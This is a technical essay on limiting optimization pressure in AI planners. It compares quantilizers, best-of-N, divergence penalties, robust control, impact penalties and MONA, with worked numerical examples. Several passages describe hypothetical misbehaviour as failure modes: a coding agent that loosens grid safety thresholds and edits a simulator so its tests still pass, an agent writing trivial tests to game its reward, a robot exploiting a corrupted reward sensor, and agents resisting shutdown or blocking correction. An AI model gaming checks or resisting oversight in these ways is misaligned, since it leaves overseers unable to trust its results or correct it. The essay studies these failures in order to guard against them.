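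For the same limit on the probability ratio, a quantilizer gets a higher average score than best-of-N. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average gains over the base distribution, in standard deviations, are:

| Largest probability ratio | Quantilizer | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.75 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.67 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.37 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.96 | 3.85 |

Raising the limit from 100 to 10,000 improves the quantilizer's predicted score by about half, but allows a hundred times as much hidden cost.

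Sriraman and Block propose drawing N answers and returning one at random from the top N/M, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M applied to a sample. Each drawn answer has at most an M/N chance of being returned, so no answer becomes more than M times as likely as it was under the base distribution, however large N is. A larger sample makes the ranking more reliable without weakening this bound. Limits on KL or chi-squared divergence restrict only averages, so they can let a very rare plan become much more than M times as likely. The cross-entropy method and gradient search have no such limit, because they can leave the base distribution.

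### When quantilizing is the best choice

Suppose an adversary sees how a planner chooses and then decides which plans are costly. It would put all the cost on the plan whose probability the planner has raised by the largest factor, so this factor determines the worst case. If the factor is limited, the planner maximizes expected predicted value by giving the plan with the highest predicted value as much probability as the limit allows, then the next highest, until the probabilities sum to one. This procedure is a quantilizer, and the argument is the idea behind Taylor's proof that no other method guarantees more when the hidden cost could be anything.

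Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides true performance into the reward the designer wrote down and a hidden part that the designer left out. If the hidden part is never positive and costs at most k on average under the base distribution, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected written reward minus k/q. Suppose that k is 2:

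| q | Expected written reward | Largest hidden cost | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| 0.1 | 75 | 20 | 55 |
| 0.01 | 85 | 200 | −115 |

The best of these choices is q = 0.1. Choosing q this way requires estimating k, and underestimating k makes q too small.

The guarantee fails if plans can also do a lot of unseen good. Suppose half the plans in the base distribution do 1,000 units of unseen harm and the other half do 1,000 units of unseen good, so the average unseen effect is zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep only the harmful half. Carey proves that if the value of the unseen effects has no upper or lower limit, only imitating the base distribution guarantees anything. If it has only a lower limit, the best guarantee comes from either full optimization or pure imitation, not from quantilizing. This is a serious problem for long-term consequences,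 because ordinary actions may have large good and bad effects that nobody can trace.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to travel forward, but the written reward measured how far it leaned. In another, a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations, so the selection happened during training.

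In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better on the true objective than agents trained to maximize the written reward, but they rarely did better than a network that imitated all the demonstrations. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation on the one-legged robot. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, including on pinball, the only task to which the guarantee applied. A shortage of data may partly explain the pinball result, since the top 1% of its 380 demonstrations is only about four.

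### Problems with the base distribution

If the base distribution causes a disaster once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause one in every 100. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from. A language model's answers are easy to sample but not necessarily safe. As with safety filters, ruling out a disaster rate of one in a million takes about three million correctly labelled samples.

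The limit applies to good plans as well as bad ones. If one in a billion research plans would cure a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds such a plan at most once in ten million tries. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that people can already do and want done somewhat better, and are much less useful for finding plans that people would almost never think of.

A uniform base distribution doesn't solve this problem. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* includes quantilizers in its analysis of why agents with many different goals would try to keep their options open. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and nine of them require the AI to keep running. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 and a uniform base distribution chooses the outcome it ranks highest, so if its ranking is random, it has a 90% chance of choosing one of those nine. A base distribution drawn from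 human behavior could make resistance to shutdown much rarer.

The same reasoning answers an objection to *satisficers*, agents that accept any plan above a set value. A satisficer might build a maximizer to act for it, because that would easily reach the required value. MIRI points out that a quantilizer is unlikely to do this if the people whose actions make up the base distribution rarely do.

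### Many decisions in a row

A quantilizer that makes ten decisions, each with q = 0.1, can make a sequence of actions 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is under the base distribution. For example, suppose a system enters ten digits, and one code opens a dangerous valve. If the base distribution picks every digit uniformly at random, it enters the code once in ten billion tries on average. If the code's next digit always gets the highest learned score, the quantilizer enters the code every time, even though the base distribution would pick each of those digits a tenth of the time.

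The increase is much smaller if each decision causes its own harm, regardless of the others, because total expected harm is then at most 1/q times the base amount, however many decisions there are. But the dangerous plans that worry alignment researchers usually involve many individually harmless steps. MPC makes the problem worse because every replan is a new decision. A robot that replans 12 times with q = 0.1 can make some action sequences a trillion times as likely as they are under the base distribution.

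The system can instead quantilize once over whole policies, picking one at the start and following it to the end. It can still react to what it observes, because a policy specifies an action for each situation. With q = 0.1, the chance of entering the dangerous code is then at most one in a billion.

Quantilizing once over complete policies, instead of separately at each decision, also gives up some performance. Suppose two decisions are each worth a random amount, uniform between 0 and 1, so the average total is 1 without selection. Quantilizing each decision separately with q = 1/8 raises the average total to 1.88 but can make some pairs of actions 64 times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing over pairs with q = 1/8 raises it to 1.67 and makes no pair more than 8 times as likely. For long tasks, good complete policies may also be so rare in the base distribution that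 the system has to draw a huge number of samples to find one.

### Quantilizing with corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applies quantilization to agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states. In one example, standing in the shower short-circuits a house robot's reward sensor, which then outputs the maximum reward. A robot that discovers this and maximizes its observed reward would stay in the shower forever.

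Their agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. Suppose at most a fraction s of the states have corrupted rewards, all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and at least a fraction 1−δ of the states have a true reward of at least δ, whatever δ is. At most s/(1−δ) of the states the agent picks from can then be worthless, so its expected true reward per step is at least

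δ × (1 − s/(1−δ))

This lower bound is highest at δ = 1 − √s, where it equals (1 − √s)². If 0.1% of the states are corrupted (s = 0.001), the agent gets at least about 0.94 out of 1 in true reward in the long run. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can get almost no true reward.

The assumptions are strong. The agent must be able to visit every state without getting stuck, which assumes away fatal accidents during exploration, and high rewards must be common.

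Everitt and colleagues also explain why quantilizing over whole policies can fail. If there is one shower but a thousand routes to it, most of the high-scoring policies may end there, so picking one at random may only change the route. Taylor's bound still holds, but it doesn't help if even a tenth of the policies in the base distribution end in the shower, because an agent with q = 0.1 could then go there every time. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by making sure that the policies the agent samples from get their rewards in different states. A quantilizer's safety therefore depends on what its designer counts as one option.

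### Aiming for a target

A planner can also aim for a moderate result. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), the designer specifies several measures of the outcome and a range of acceptable values, called an aspiration. At deployment, the planner looks for a policy whose expected results fall within that range.

Suppose a delivery robot should deliver six packages on average. It delivers four on a slow route and ten on a fast one, so it can meet the target by taking the fast route a third of the time and the slow route otherwise. Many other policies would also average six, so the designer can choose among them by other criteria, such as caution.

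Aiming for a lower score reduces the optimizer's curse, because scores tend to be more overestimated for higher-scoring plans. But if ordinary plans almost never reach the target, the planner must still consider extreme ones.

A modest target can still allow dangerous methods because it doesn't restrict how the planner reaches it. The planner can meet the target on average while its results vary widely. A robot that delivers either 0 or 12 packages with equal probability still averages six. The designer could add a second measure to limit the variation, but would have to anticipate the need for it. The planner also uses its learned model to predict these averages, so it may miss the target if the model is wrong.

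Combining a target with a base distribution would give the same kind of guarantee as a quantilizer. If the planner draws from the base distribution until it finds a plan predicted to fall within the target range, and 20% of draws do, no plan becomes more than five times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The average hidden harm is therefore at most five times that of plans drawn directly from the base distribution.

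### Penalizing side effects

Reward functions usually leave out most of the things people don't want damaged. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, list avoiding unintended consequences, even when the objective is imperfect, as one of two main technical obstacles to alignment. An *impact penalty* tries to do this by subtracting a measure of how much a plan changes the world:

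score = predicted reward − λ × predicted impact

For example, suppose a robot can fetch a box by a direct route, which has a reward of 10 but breaks a vase and has an impact of 6, or by a detour with a reward of 8 and an impact of 1. Each route's score is its reward minus λ times its impact. With λ = 1, the detour scores 7 and the direct route scores 4, so the robot takes the detour. With λ = 0.2, the direct route scores 8.8 and the detour scores 7.8, so the robot takes the direct route and breaks the vase.

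Impact is hard to measure without listing everything that matters. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) develops a method called attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could achieve a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. Breaking a vase, for example, makes any goal that involves the vase harder to achieve. Gaining control of a bank account makes many goals easier, so the method penalizes that too. A designer can add the penalty to the reward during training or to the planner's score at deployment.

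Doing nothing is sometimes a poor baseline. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence, discusses this problem for systems that fall back on inaction when a monitor detects danger. If a self-driving car is heading for a wall, stopping its controller doesn't make it safe. An impact penalty that compares steering away with inaction would count it as a large impact.

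An impact penalty also gives a planner a second learned quantity to exploit. A quantilizer's bound avoids this problem because it doesn't use an estimate of the harm. The penalty can also discourage plans that are meant to have large effects, such as eliminating a disease.

### Short-horizon training with approval

Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), which Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2025, rewards an AI during training only for results within a limited time after each action. In their main example, described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, an AI writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If training rewards it for passing its own tests, it learns to write tests that are easy to pass.

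With MONA, the reward for writing tests depends on how useful they look to an overseer, not on whether the program later passes them. Suppose the program passes thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial ones 100% of the time. Ordinary training favors the trivial tests, but MONA favors the thorough ones if the overseer rates them 0.8 and the trivial ones 0.3. The overseer only has to notice that the trivial tests aren't very good, not that they are a way to cheat.

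Farquhar and colleagues found that this prevents multi-step reward hacking in language model agents, including in the test-writing example. The overseer may also be able to recognize good plans that they wouldn't have come up with themselves, just as a programmer can often see that a test covers an important case they hadn't thought of. But a powerful AI could still find bad plans that look good to the overseer. Training can also fail to teach good long-term strategies if the overseer doesn't recognize them.

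MONA applies only during training, and the trained system can still make long plans at deployment. If engineers then add a search that tries many complete sequences of tests and programs and keeps the one with the best final score, the search will again favor easy tests. MONA therefore doesn't replace limits on planning-time optimization.

### Does weaker optimization cost too much?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* doesn't expect the benefits of quantilizers or satisficers to justify their drawbacks, because weaker optimization "uniformly restricts the agent's planning and execution capabilities". It is more hopeful about MONA, the only limited-optimization method it describes as having been tested in frontier AI systems.

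The strongest reply is that much of the lost performance was never real, as suggested by the reward overoptimization that Gao and colleagues found. A quantilizer's KL divergence from the base distribution is log(1/q), so Aouad and colleagues' formula for how much selection the training data can support also applies to quantilizers. Suppose a reward model learns from 300,000 comparisons spread over 1,000 unrelated prompts. Each prompt then has at most 600 relevant responses in the data. Lowering q below about 1/600 can't raise the formula's limit on the true gain, so a planner using this reward model loses little by optimizing less.

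Developers already limit optimization in some ways. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that language model training often penalizes distance from the original model, and that stopping training early also limits optimization.

This reply has two limits. First, the amount of optimization that gives the best average performance may still be unsafe. If one answer in a million from the base distribution is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 1/600 could give a disastrous answer up to about once in 1,700 tries. Second, when the reward is reliable, as it is for mathematical proofs that a computer can check, more search does find better answers, so limiting it makes the results worse. DeepMind's judgment seems right for those tasks but too pessimistic for tasks with a poor learned reward.

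The limits can also vary between decisions. A system could search hard for a proof and use a q close to 1 when deciding whether to delete files or send money. Taylor's paper considers something similar, a quantilizer that has low impact only in a chosen domain. Unlike a uniform limit, a varying one would require the designer to be sure which decisions are dangerous.

### Does full optimization lead to catastrophe?

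Marklund and colleagues argue that a very capable AI will cause a catastrophe unless it is limited. They consider an agent that knows exactly how its environment works and maximizes a fixed proxy, based only on outcomes, for what people want. In their example, a coding agent manages the software for a power grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes make a major blackout much more likely.

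They define catastrophe as performance below a threshold that lies between two reference values. The first is the value of acting with no knowledge of the environment or of people's preferences, which is usually harmless, as when an untrained robot falls over. The second is the value of skillfully pursuing a random goal, which they expect to be far lower because it could mean rearranging the world in ways unrelated to what people want.

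The later *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) replaces both values. It compares an agent's results with what would happen if nobody deployed it, and with a simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. If these two outcomes are worth 100 and 0, a robot that breaks a vase might score 99.9, and one that undoes most of what people have built might score 10. This is clearer, but performance is an average, so a 1% chance of losing everything scores 99, which looks like minor damage.

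The main theorem in the earlier paper gives the least information about people's preferences that the proxy must contain for the agent to reach the threshold:

bits required ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips. The first comes up heads with probability equal to the safety threshold, and the second with probability slightly above the value of pursuing a random goal. If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001, D is about 4 bits. The bound divides D by p because designers must specify the proxy before they know which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to identify a good outcome for every case. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least about four million bits.

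That is only about 500 kilobytes. People would have to make millions of comparisons to supply that much information, but a reward model built on a language model has already learned something about human preferences from trillions of words of text. Marklund and colleagues expect the proxy to need far more. They suggest that describing a single outcome for a coding agent, including all its future prompts and logs, might take terabytes, and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

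This estimate relies on the theorem's least realistic assumption, that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, learning that one outcome is terrible gives no information about another that differs by a single character in a log file. Real preferences follow patterns, so a short rule can exclude a huge number of bad outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues try to address this with a second theorem, which divides outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, and rewards for different groups are independent. Here p is the chance of reaching a group. They argue that p could be as small as before, but they assume that either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is. Suppose instead that each outcome independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and a group contains ten million outcomes. The chance that at least one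 is attainable is then 99.995%, and the requirement falls from four million bits to about four. The true requirement is probably somewhere between these two figures, and the theorem doesn't show where.

The theorem also assumes that which outcomes are attainable is independent of what people want. The later paper gives a reason to doubt this. People have long shaped the world to suit themselves, so the outcomes that are easiest to reach reflect their preferences. The assumption is more plausible for an AI powerful enough to reach almost any outcome.

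The objective also never changes in this model. Marklund and colleagues say designers could do better by correcting the objective as they observe the agent, or by having the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Neither helps if the first serious mistake is irreversible, or if the agent prevents the corrections.

A third theorem supports limited optimization more directly. For any positive amount of information about people's preferences, there is a proxy and a level of optimization that together do better than acting with no information. The agent maximizes the proxy reward with a penalty on its KL divergence from the best uninformed policies. The theorem requires only that some of those policies sometimes turn out better than others. But it doesn't establish how large the improvement is, how to find the right level of optimization, or whether the proxy designers have is one that works.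 It shows that weaker optimization can be useful, but doesn't resolve DeepMind's concern about how much performance it loses.

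## The same planning problem under each method

Each method guards against a different kind of error, so their guarantees are hard to compare directly. It helps to apply them all to one small problem. The following is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. A planner has to choose one of 1,000 plans, which are all equally likely under its base distribution:

| Plans | Predicted value | True value | Second model's prediction | Predicted safety margin |
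|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 worthless plans | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 99 good plans | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 bad plan | 2 | −10 | −10 | 0.15 |

The planner's model is exactly right about 99.9% of the plans, but a planner that maximizes predicted value returns the bad plan every time and gets −10. Picking a plan at random would get 0.089 on average.

### Limiting the search

Best-of-N returns the bad plan whenever it draws it, and returns a worthless plan only if it draws nothing else. If it can draw the same plan more than once, its average true value is

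11 × 0.999^N − 0.9^N − 10

Here 0.999^N is the chance of never drawing the bad plan, and 0.9^N is the chance of drawing only worthless ones.

| N | Chance of returning the bad plan | Chance of returning a worthless plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 34.9% | 0.54 |
| 20 | 2.0% | 12.2% | 0.66 |
| 30 | 3.0% | 4.2% | 0.63 |
| 100 | 9.5% | almost 0% | −0.05 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | almost 0% | −5.96 |

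The average peaks at N = 22. After that, the planner almost always has a good plan already, so extra draws mostly add chances to find the bad one.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps the bad plan and the 99 good ones, so it averages 0.89. Best-of-10 has almost the same 1% chance of returning the bad plan, but does worse because it often draws no good plan. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer keeps the bad plan and only nine good ones, and its average drops to −0.10.

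Chi-squared pessimism averages 0.78 at best, when β is about 0.1. It gives more weight to plans with higher scores, so the bad plan is twice as likely as any single good plan. With β = 0.01, the average falls to −0.20.

Some planners instead raise the scores of typical plans and return the plan with the highest total. That doesn't help here because all 1,000 plans are equally typical, so they all get the same bonus and the bad plan still has the highest total. Carey points out that this kind of planner can end up always choosing the same action, and that the hidden harm is then unlimited in a continuous action space.

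Choosing N = 22 or q = 0.1 is easy only because we know the true values. Khattar and colleagues tried a softened best-of-N on their robots, picking among 75 candidates with probabilities that rose with the score. This helped modestly, but no single setting was best for both safety and task performance under every type of simulator error.

### Adding information about the error

Max-min planning scores each plan by the lower of the two models' predictions. The bad plan scores −10, a good one 0.8 and a worthless one 0, so the planner picks a good plan and gets a true reward of 1. Without the second model, it would pick the bad plan. Max-min planning can also be too cautious, since the planner would pick a worthless plan if the second model wrongly scored the good ones at −1.

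Constraint tightening uses the last column. A negative margin means that a plan breaks a safety limit. Suppose the bad plan's true margin is −0.05, so the model overstates it by 0.2. If the planner accepts only plans with a predicted margin of at least 0.2, it rejects the bad plan and returns a good one. With a threshold of 0.1, it accepts the bad plan and gets −10. With a threshold above 0.3, it rejects every plan.

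The engineers' bound is useful because it applies to the error in the margin rather than the error in the value. The model overstates the bad plan's value by 12, so a bound on the value error would have to be at least 12, which is useless when all the predictions lie between 0 and 2. The error of 12 comes from an error of only 0.2 in the margin, which was just enough to move the plan across a limit.

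### What each method needs and guarantees

"Hidden cost" in this table means harm that the planner's score leaves out.

| Method | What engineers must know | What it limits | Does more search weaken the limit? | If the assumption is wrong | Cost in performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tube MPC | The largest model error at every permitted state and input | The state and inputs, to their permitted ranges | No | The system can cross a limit, or the planner can run out of permitted plans | Wide margins rule out good plans |
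| Margins from typical plans | Prediction errors on plans like the one it will choose | The violation rate for such plans | Yes | Violations are more common than stated | Wide margins rule out good plans |
| Max-min planning | A set that contains the true model | How far true value can fall, to the worst-case score | No | The planner can choose a plan that every model overrates | Rejects good plans that one model scores low |
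| Best-of-N | The average hidden cost under the base distribution | Average hidden cost, to N times the base level | Yes, in proportion to N | Hidden cost exceeds the estimate by up to N times the mistake | A small N misses good plans |
| Chi-squared pessimism | The scores' average squared error and the target's coverage ratio | The shortfall from a target policy | No, if β stays fixed | β may be too small to prevent overoptimization | Often returns plans below the top score |
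| Quantilizer | The average hidden cost under the base distribution | Average hidden cost, to 1/q times the base level | Not in one decision, but yes over a series | Hidden cost exceeds the estimate by up to 1/q times the mistake | Rarely finds plans that are rare in the base distribution |
| Best-of-N with a learned filter | How often the base distribution produces an unsafe answer that passes | The chance that the pool contains such an answer | Yes, roughly in proportion to N | The system returns unsafe answers that the filter rates as safe | Rejects some safe answers |

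The information in the second column is rarely easy to get. *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* (2023) describes exact disturbance bounds as hard to determine in practice. A quantilizer's hidden cost is also hard to determine, because nobody can measure a cost they haven't thought of. Engineers have to infer it from how rarely ordinary behavior ends badly.

The methods also differ in how suddenly they fail. Tightening by 0.16 gives the planner a value of 1, but tightening by 0.14 gives it −10. A quantilizer's losses grow in proportion to the mistake. If the bad plan is worth −22 instead of −10, its hidden loss doubles, and the average with q = 0.1 falls from 0.89 to 0.77.

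A controller can also be designed to fail gradually. In *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (2022), the controller treats its state limits as soft and makes no assumption about the size of the disturbances. The bounds on how much its behavior can worsen then depend continuously on the disturbances' total energy. In exchange, the controller no longer guarantees that the state stays within its limits.

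### Bounding the error or bounding the search

Robust control bounds the model's error on any plan, then lets the planner optimize fully within that bound. Quantilizers and divergence limits restrict how far the planner can move from the base distribution, and they do not require knowing the model's error on any particular plan. Two changes to the example show the effect of this difference.

The first change replaces 100 of the worthless plans with copies of the bad plan. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 now keeps 100 plans, all of them bad, and gets −10. Tightening by 0.2 removes every copy, and the planner still gets 1.

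The next case again has a single bad plan, but its predicted margin is 0.3, like the others, because its harm doesn't break any limit the engineers wrote down. Tightening no longer removes it, so the maximizer gets −10. The quantilizer still averages 0.89.

Robust control therefore suits harms that engineers can describe in advance, even if the base distribution produces them often. An example is a factory robot that must stay out of a marked area. A quantilizer suits harms that nobody has described, as long as the base distribution rarely produces them. It is a better fit for an AI that writes business plans, where nobody could list everything that might go wrong. I think this difference is the most useful basis for choosing between the two methods.

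The contrast isn't absolute, though, because a limit on search guarantees nothing unless engineers know something about the error. A planner's average optimism is the sum over all plans of

base probability × coverage ratio × error

with the coverage ratio taken for the planner's own choices. A standard result, Hölder's inequality, bounds this sum in several ways, depending on what engineers know about the error:

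| What engineers know | What the planner must limit | Bound on optimism | Value for the quantilizer with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest error, 12 | Nothing | 12 | 12 |
| The root-mean-square error, 0.38 | The average coverage ratio, C | 0.38 × √C | 1.2 |
| The average error, 0.012, which is never negative for any plan | The largest coverage ratio | 0.012 × the largest ratio | 0.12 |

The quantilizer predicts 1.01 on average and gets 0.89, so its actual optimism is 0.12. The less engineers know about individual plans, the more strictly the planner has to limit its search. If they have a bound on every plan's error, the planner needs no limit. If they know only the average error, they can't tell how large the error is for any single plan, so the planner has to cap every plan's probability.

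Limiting the search can be a form of worst-case planning. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that penalizing divergence protects a policy against the worst change to the reward within a limited set. The argument for quantilizers likewise assumes an adversary who chooses the hidden costs. Robust control and divergence limits therefore both use an uncertainty set, but the set usually covers errors in the dynamics in robust control and covers errors in the reward under divergence limits.

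Robust control has an advantage when the planner makes many decisions, because tightening by 0.2 rules out the bad plan every time. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a 1% chance of choosing the bad plan at each decision, so over 100 independent decisions it has a 63% chance of choosing it at least once. That may be acceptable if each mistake loses 10 points, but not if the first one destroys the robot.

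### Combining tightened limits with a quantilizer

A planner can remove the plans that fail the tightened limits and then quantilize among the rest. The next table gives the average true value when the tightening is large enough to remove the bad plan and when it isn't:

| Planner | Enough tightening | Too little tightening |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer within tightened limits | 1 | −10 |
| Quantilizer alone, q = 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
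| Quantilizer within tightened limits, q = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Tightening removes the remaining 1% chance of disaster, and quantilizing prevents a ruinous loss if the bound is wrong. Compared with maximizing within the same limits, quantilizing does 0.01 worse when the bound is right and 10.89 better when it is wrong. Quantilizing is therefore worthwhile here if the chance of a wrong bound is more than about 1 in 1,200.

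The quantilizer protects against errors with little loss of value only because good plans are common. If just nine plans were worth 1, it would average 0.09 within the correct limits, while a maximizer would still get 1. For a task that requires a rare plan, engineers would have to choose a smaller q and rely more on the error bound.

Removing plans first also weakens the quantilizer's bound. If only a fifth of the base distribution passes the tightened limits, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make some plans 50 times as likely as they were originally. The remaining plans may be mostly unusual, and the engineers' evidence that ordinary behavior is safe may not apply to them.

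Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter accepts inputs from any planner, so it could instead correct the quantilizer's choice afterwards. The factor of 1/q would still hold, but relative to ordinary behavior corrected by the filter. Engineers would need to know that this corrected behavior is rarely harmful, but they may never have observed it.

### Combining a filter with limited search

For language models, Wachi and colleagues derive a bound that includes both a learned filter's error and the strength of the search. With chi-squared pessimism among the answers that pass the filter, the chance of returning an unsafe one is at most

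ε²/(b²p) + (ε/b) × √(R/(βp))

Here ε is the filter's root-mean-square error, b is the passing score, p is the share of answers that pass, and R is the range of the reward scores. The first term limits the share of unsafe answers among those that pass, and the second limits how much selection can add.

For example, let ε be 0.03, b 0.95, p 0.4, R 4 and β 1. The first term is 0.25% and the second is 10%, so nearly all of the permitted risk comes from selection. Quadrupling the penalty's strength halves the second term and lowers the total to 5.2%. Reducing the filter's error to 0.01 instead lowers both terms, for a total of 3.4%.

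### Combining several models with limited search

Max-min planning and a limit on search also work together. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, study language models trained with a penalty on KL divergence and uncertain reward scores. They replace the scores from several reward models with

−t × log(average of exp(−score/t))

As t approaches zero, this approaches the lowest score, as in max-min planning. As t grows, it approaches the average. Suppose the designers have 20 models, 19 that agree with the planner's own model and one that agrees with the second model in the example. The average is 1.40 for the bad plan and 0.99 for a good one, so a planner that uses the average picks the bad plan. With t = 20, the bad plan still scores higher, at 1.19 to 0.99. With t = 10, its score drops to 0.90, and the planner picks a good plan.

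Hahami and colleagues set t equal to the strength of the KL penalty for simplicity, but they note that t controls how cautious the planner is about the reward, while the penalty strength controls how far the planner moves from the base distribution. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) similarly maximizes the lowest of several reward estimates under a KL penalty.

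The limit on search matters most when all the models make the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the models' scores alone aren't enough to detect such a mistake. If a plan's true value were lower and every model's error higher by the same amount, the scores would be unchanged. Detecting the mistake therefore requires outside evidence or further assumptions. Adding models doesn't help much either. If the errors of ten equally accurate models have an average correlation of 0.5, averaging their scores reduces the error only as much as averaging 1.8 independent models would.

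If all 20 models score the bad plan at 2, a planner that maximizes the average score, the minimum score or anything in between will choose it. Quantilizing with q = 0.1 still limits the chance of choosing it to 1%.

### Letting the measured error set the search

The combinations so far set the two limits separately. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) instead use an estimate of the model's error to decide how hard to search. Their robot planner samples action sequences around the one planned by a policy trained to imitate demonstrations. It then averages the samples, giving more weight to those that a learned reward model scores highly, and executes the first action of the result.

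If the errors have standard deviation σ across the sampled plans, they prove that the true gain from choosing plans by score is at least

predicted gain − σ × √(C − 1)

where C is the average coverage ratio of the weights. Chi-squared pessimism with the right β maximizes this guaranteed gain. If σ is at least as large as the standard deviation of the scores themselves, no choice of weights can guarantee a gain, and the best worst-case policy is not to search.

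The 1,000-plan problem is such a case. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.38, larger than the scores' 0.30, so the planner stays at the base distribution and averages 0.089. This caution could be justified, even though the result is far below the quantilizer's 0.89, because an error of this size could mean that the model overrates each of the top 100 plans by 1.26. Those plans would then be worth less than zero on average. The quantilizer's guarantee rules this out by assuming an average hidden cost of 0.012, about a tenth of what such overrating would require.

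Since σ is unknown in practice, Bakshi and Bose estimate it from 100 pairs of the planner's own sampled plans. They check how often the reward model ranks each pair correctly, convert that into a correlation with true return, and set the search strength accordingly. The table gives the true return in simulation, mostly with true returns used to rank the calibration pairs:

| Task | Imitation policy | Hard search | Calibrated search | Hard search with the true reward |
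|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 412 | 262 | 357 | 980 |
| Hopper | 502 | 356 | 539 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 504 | 840 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 216 | 852 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 436 | 959 | 1,139 |

By limiting the search, calibration prevented most of the damage that hard search did with a poor reward model, but it beat the imitation policy only on Hopper. With the human labels, it always turned the search off. It also achieved a somewhat lower return than hard search on a window-opening task where hard search helped.

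The ordinary accuracy test did not detect the problem. With 500 synthetic labels, the drawer's reward model ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with true return among the planner's own plans. Disagreement among five reward models wasn't reliable either, because it understated the error by a factor of up to 2.8.

A deployed robot would need a person to rank the calibration pairs. When one author ranked them for a reward model trained on that author's own labels, the robot opened the drawer in 5 of 10 runs. It succeeded every time with the other author's rankings. Someone who shares the reward model's mistakes can't detect them, just as models that share an error can't detect it.

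Rare errors are another weakness. In the 1,000-plan problem, 100 random pairs would miss the bad plan 82% of the time. The reward model would then appear perfect, and without a correction for ties the planner would search at full strength and return the bad plan. A quantilizer with a fixed q avoids this because it doesn't search harder when the evidence looks good.

Improving the reward model on the states the planner visits helped more than any other change Bakshi and Bose tested. When they took half of the 500 drawer labels from the planner's own runs, hard search's return rose from 504 to 834. Scoring plans by the average of five such models minus one standard deviation raised it to 975, above the imitation policy's return.
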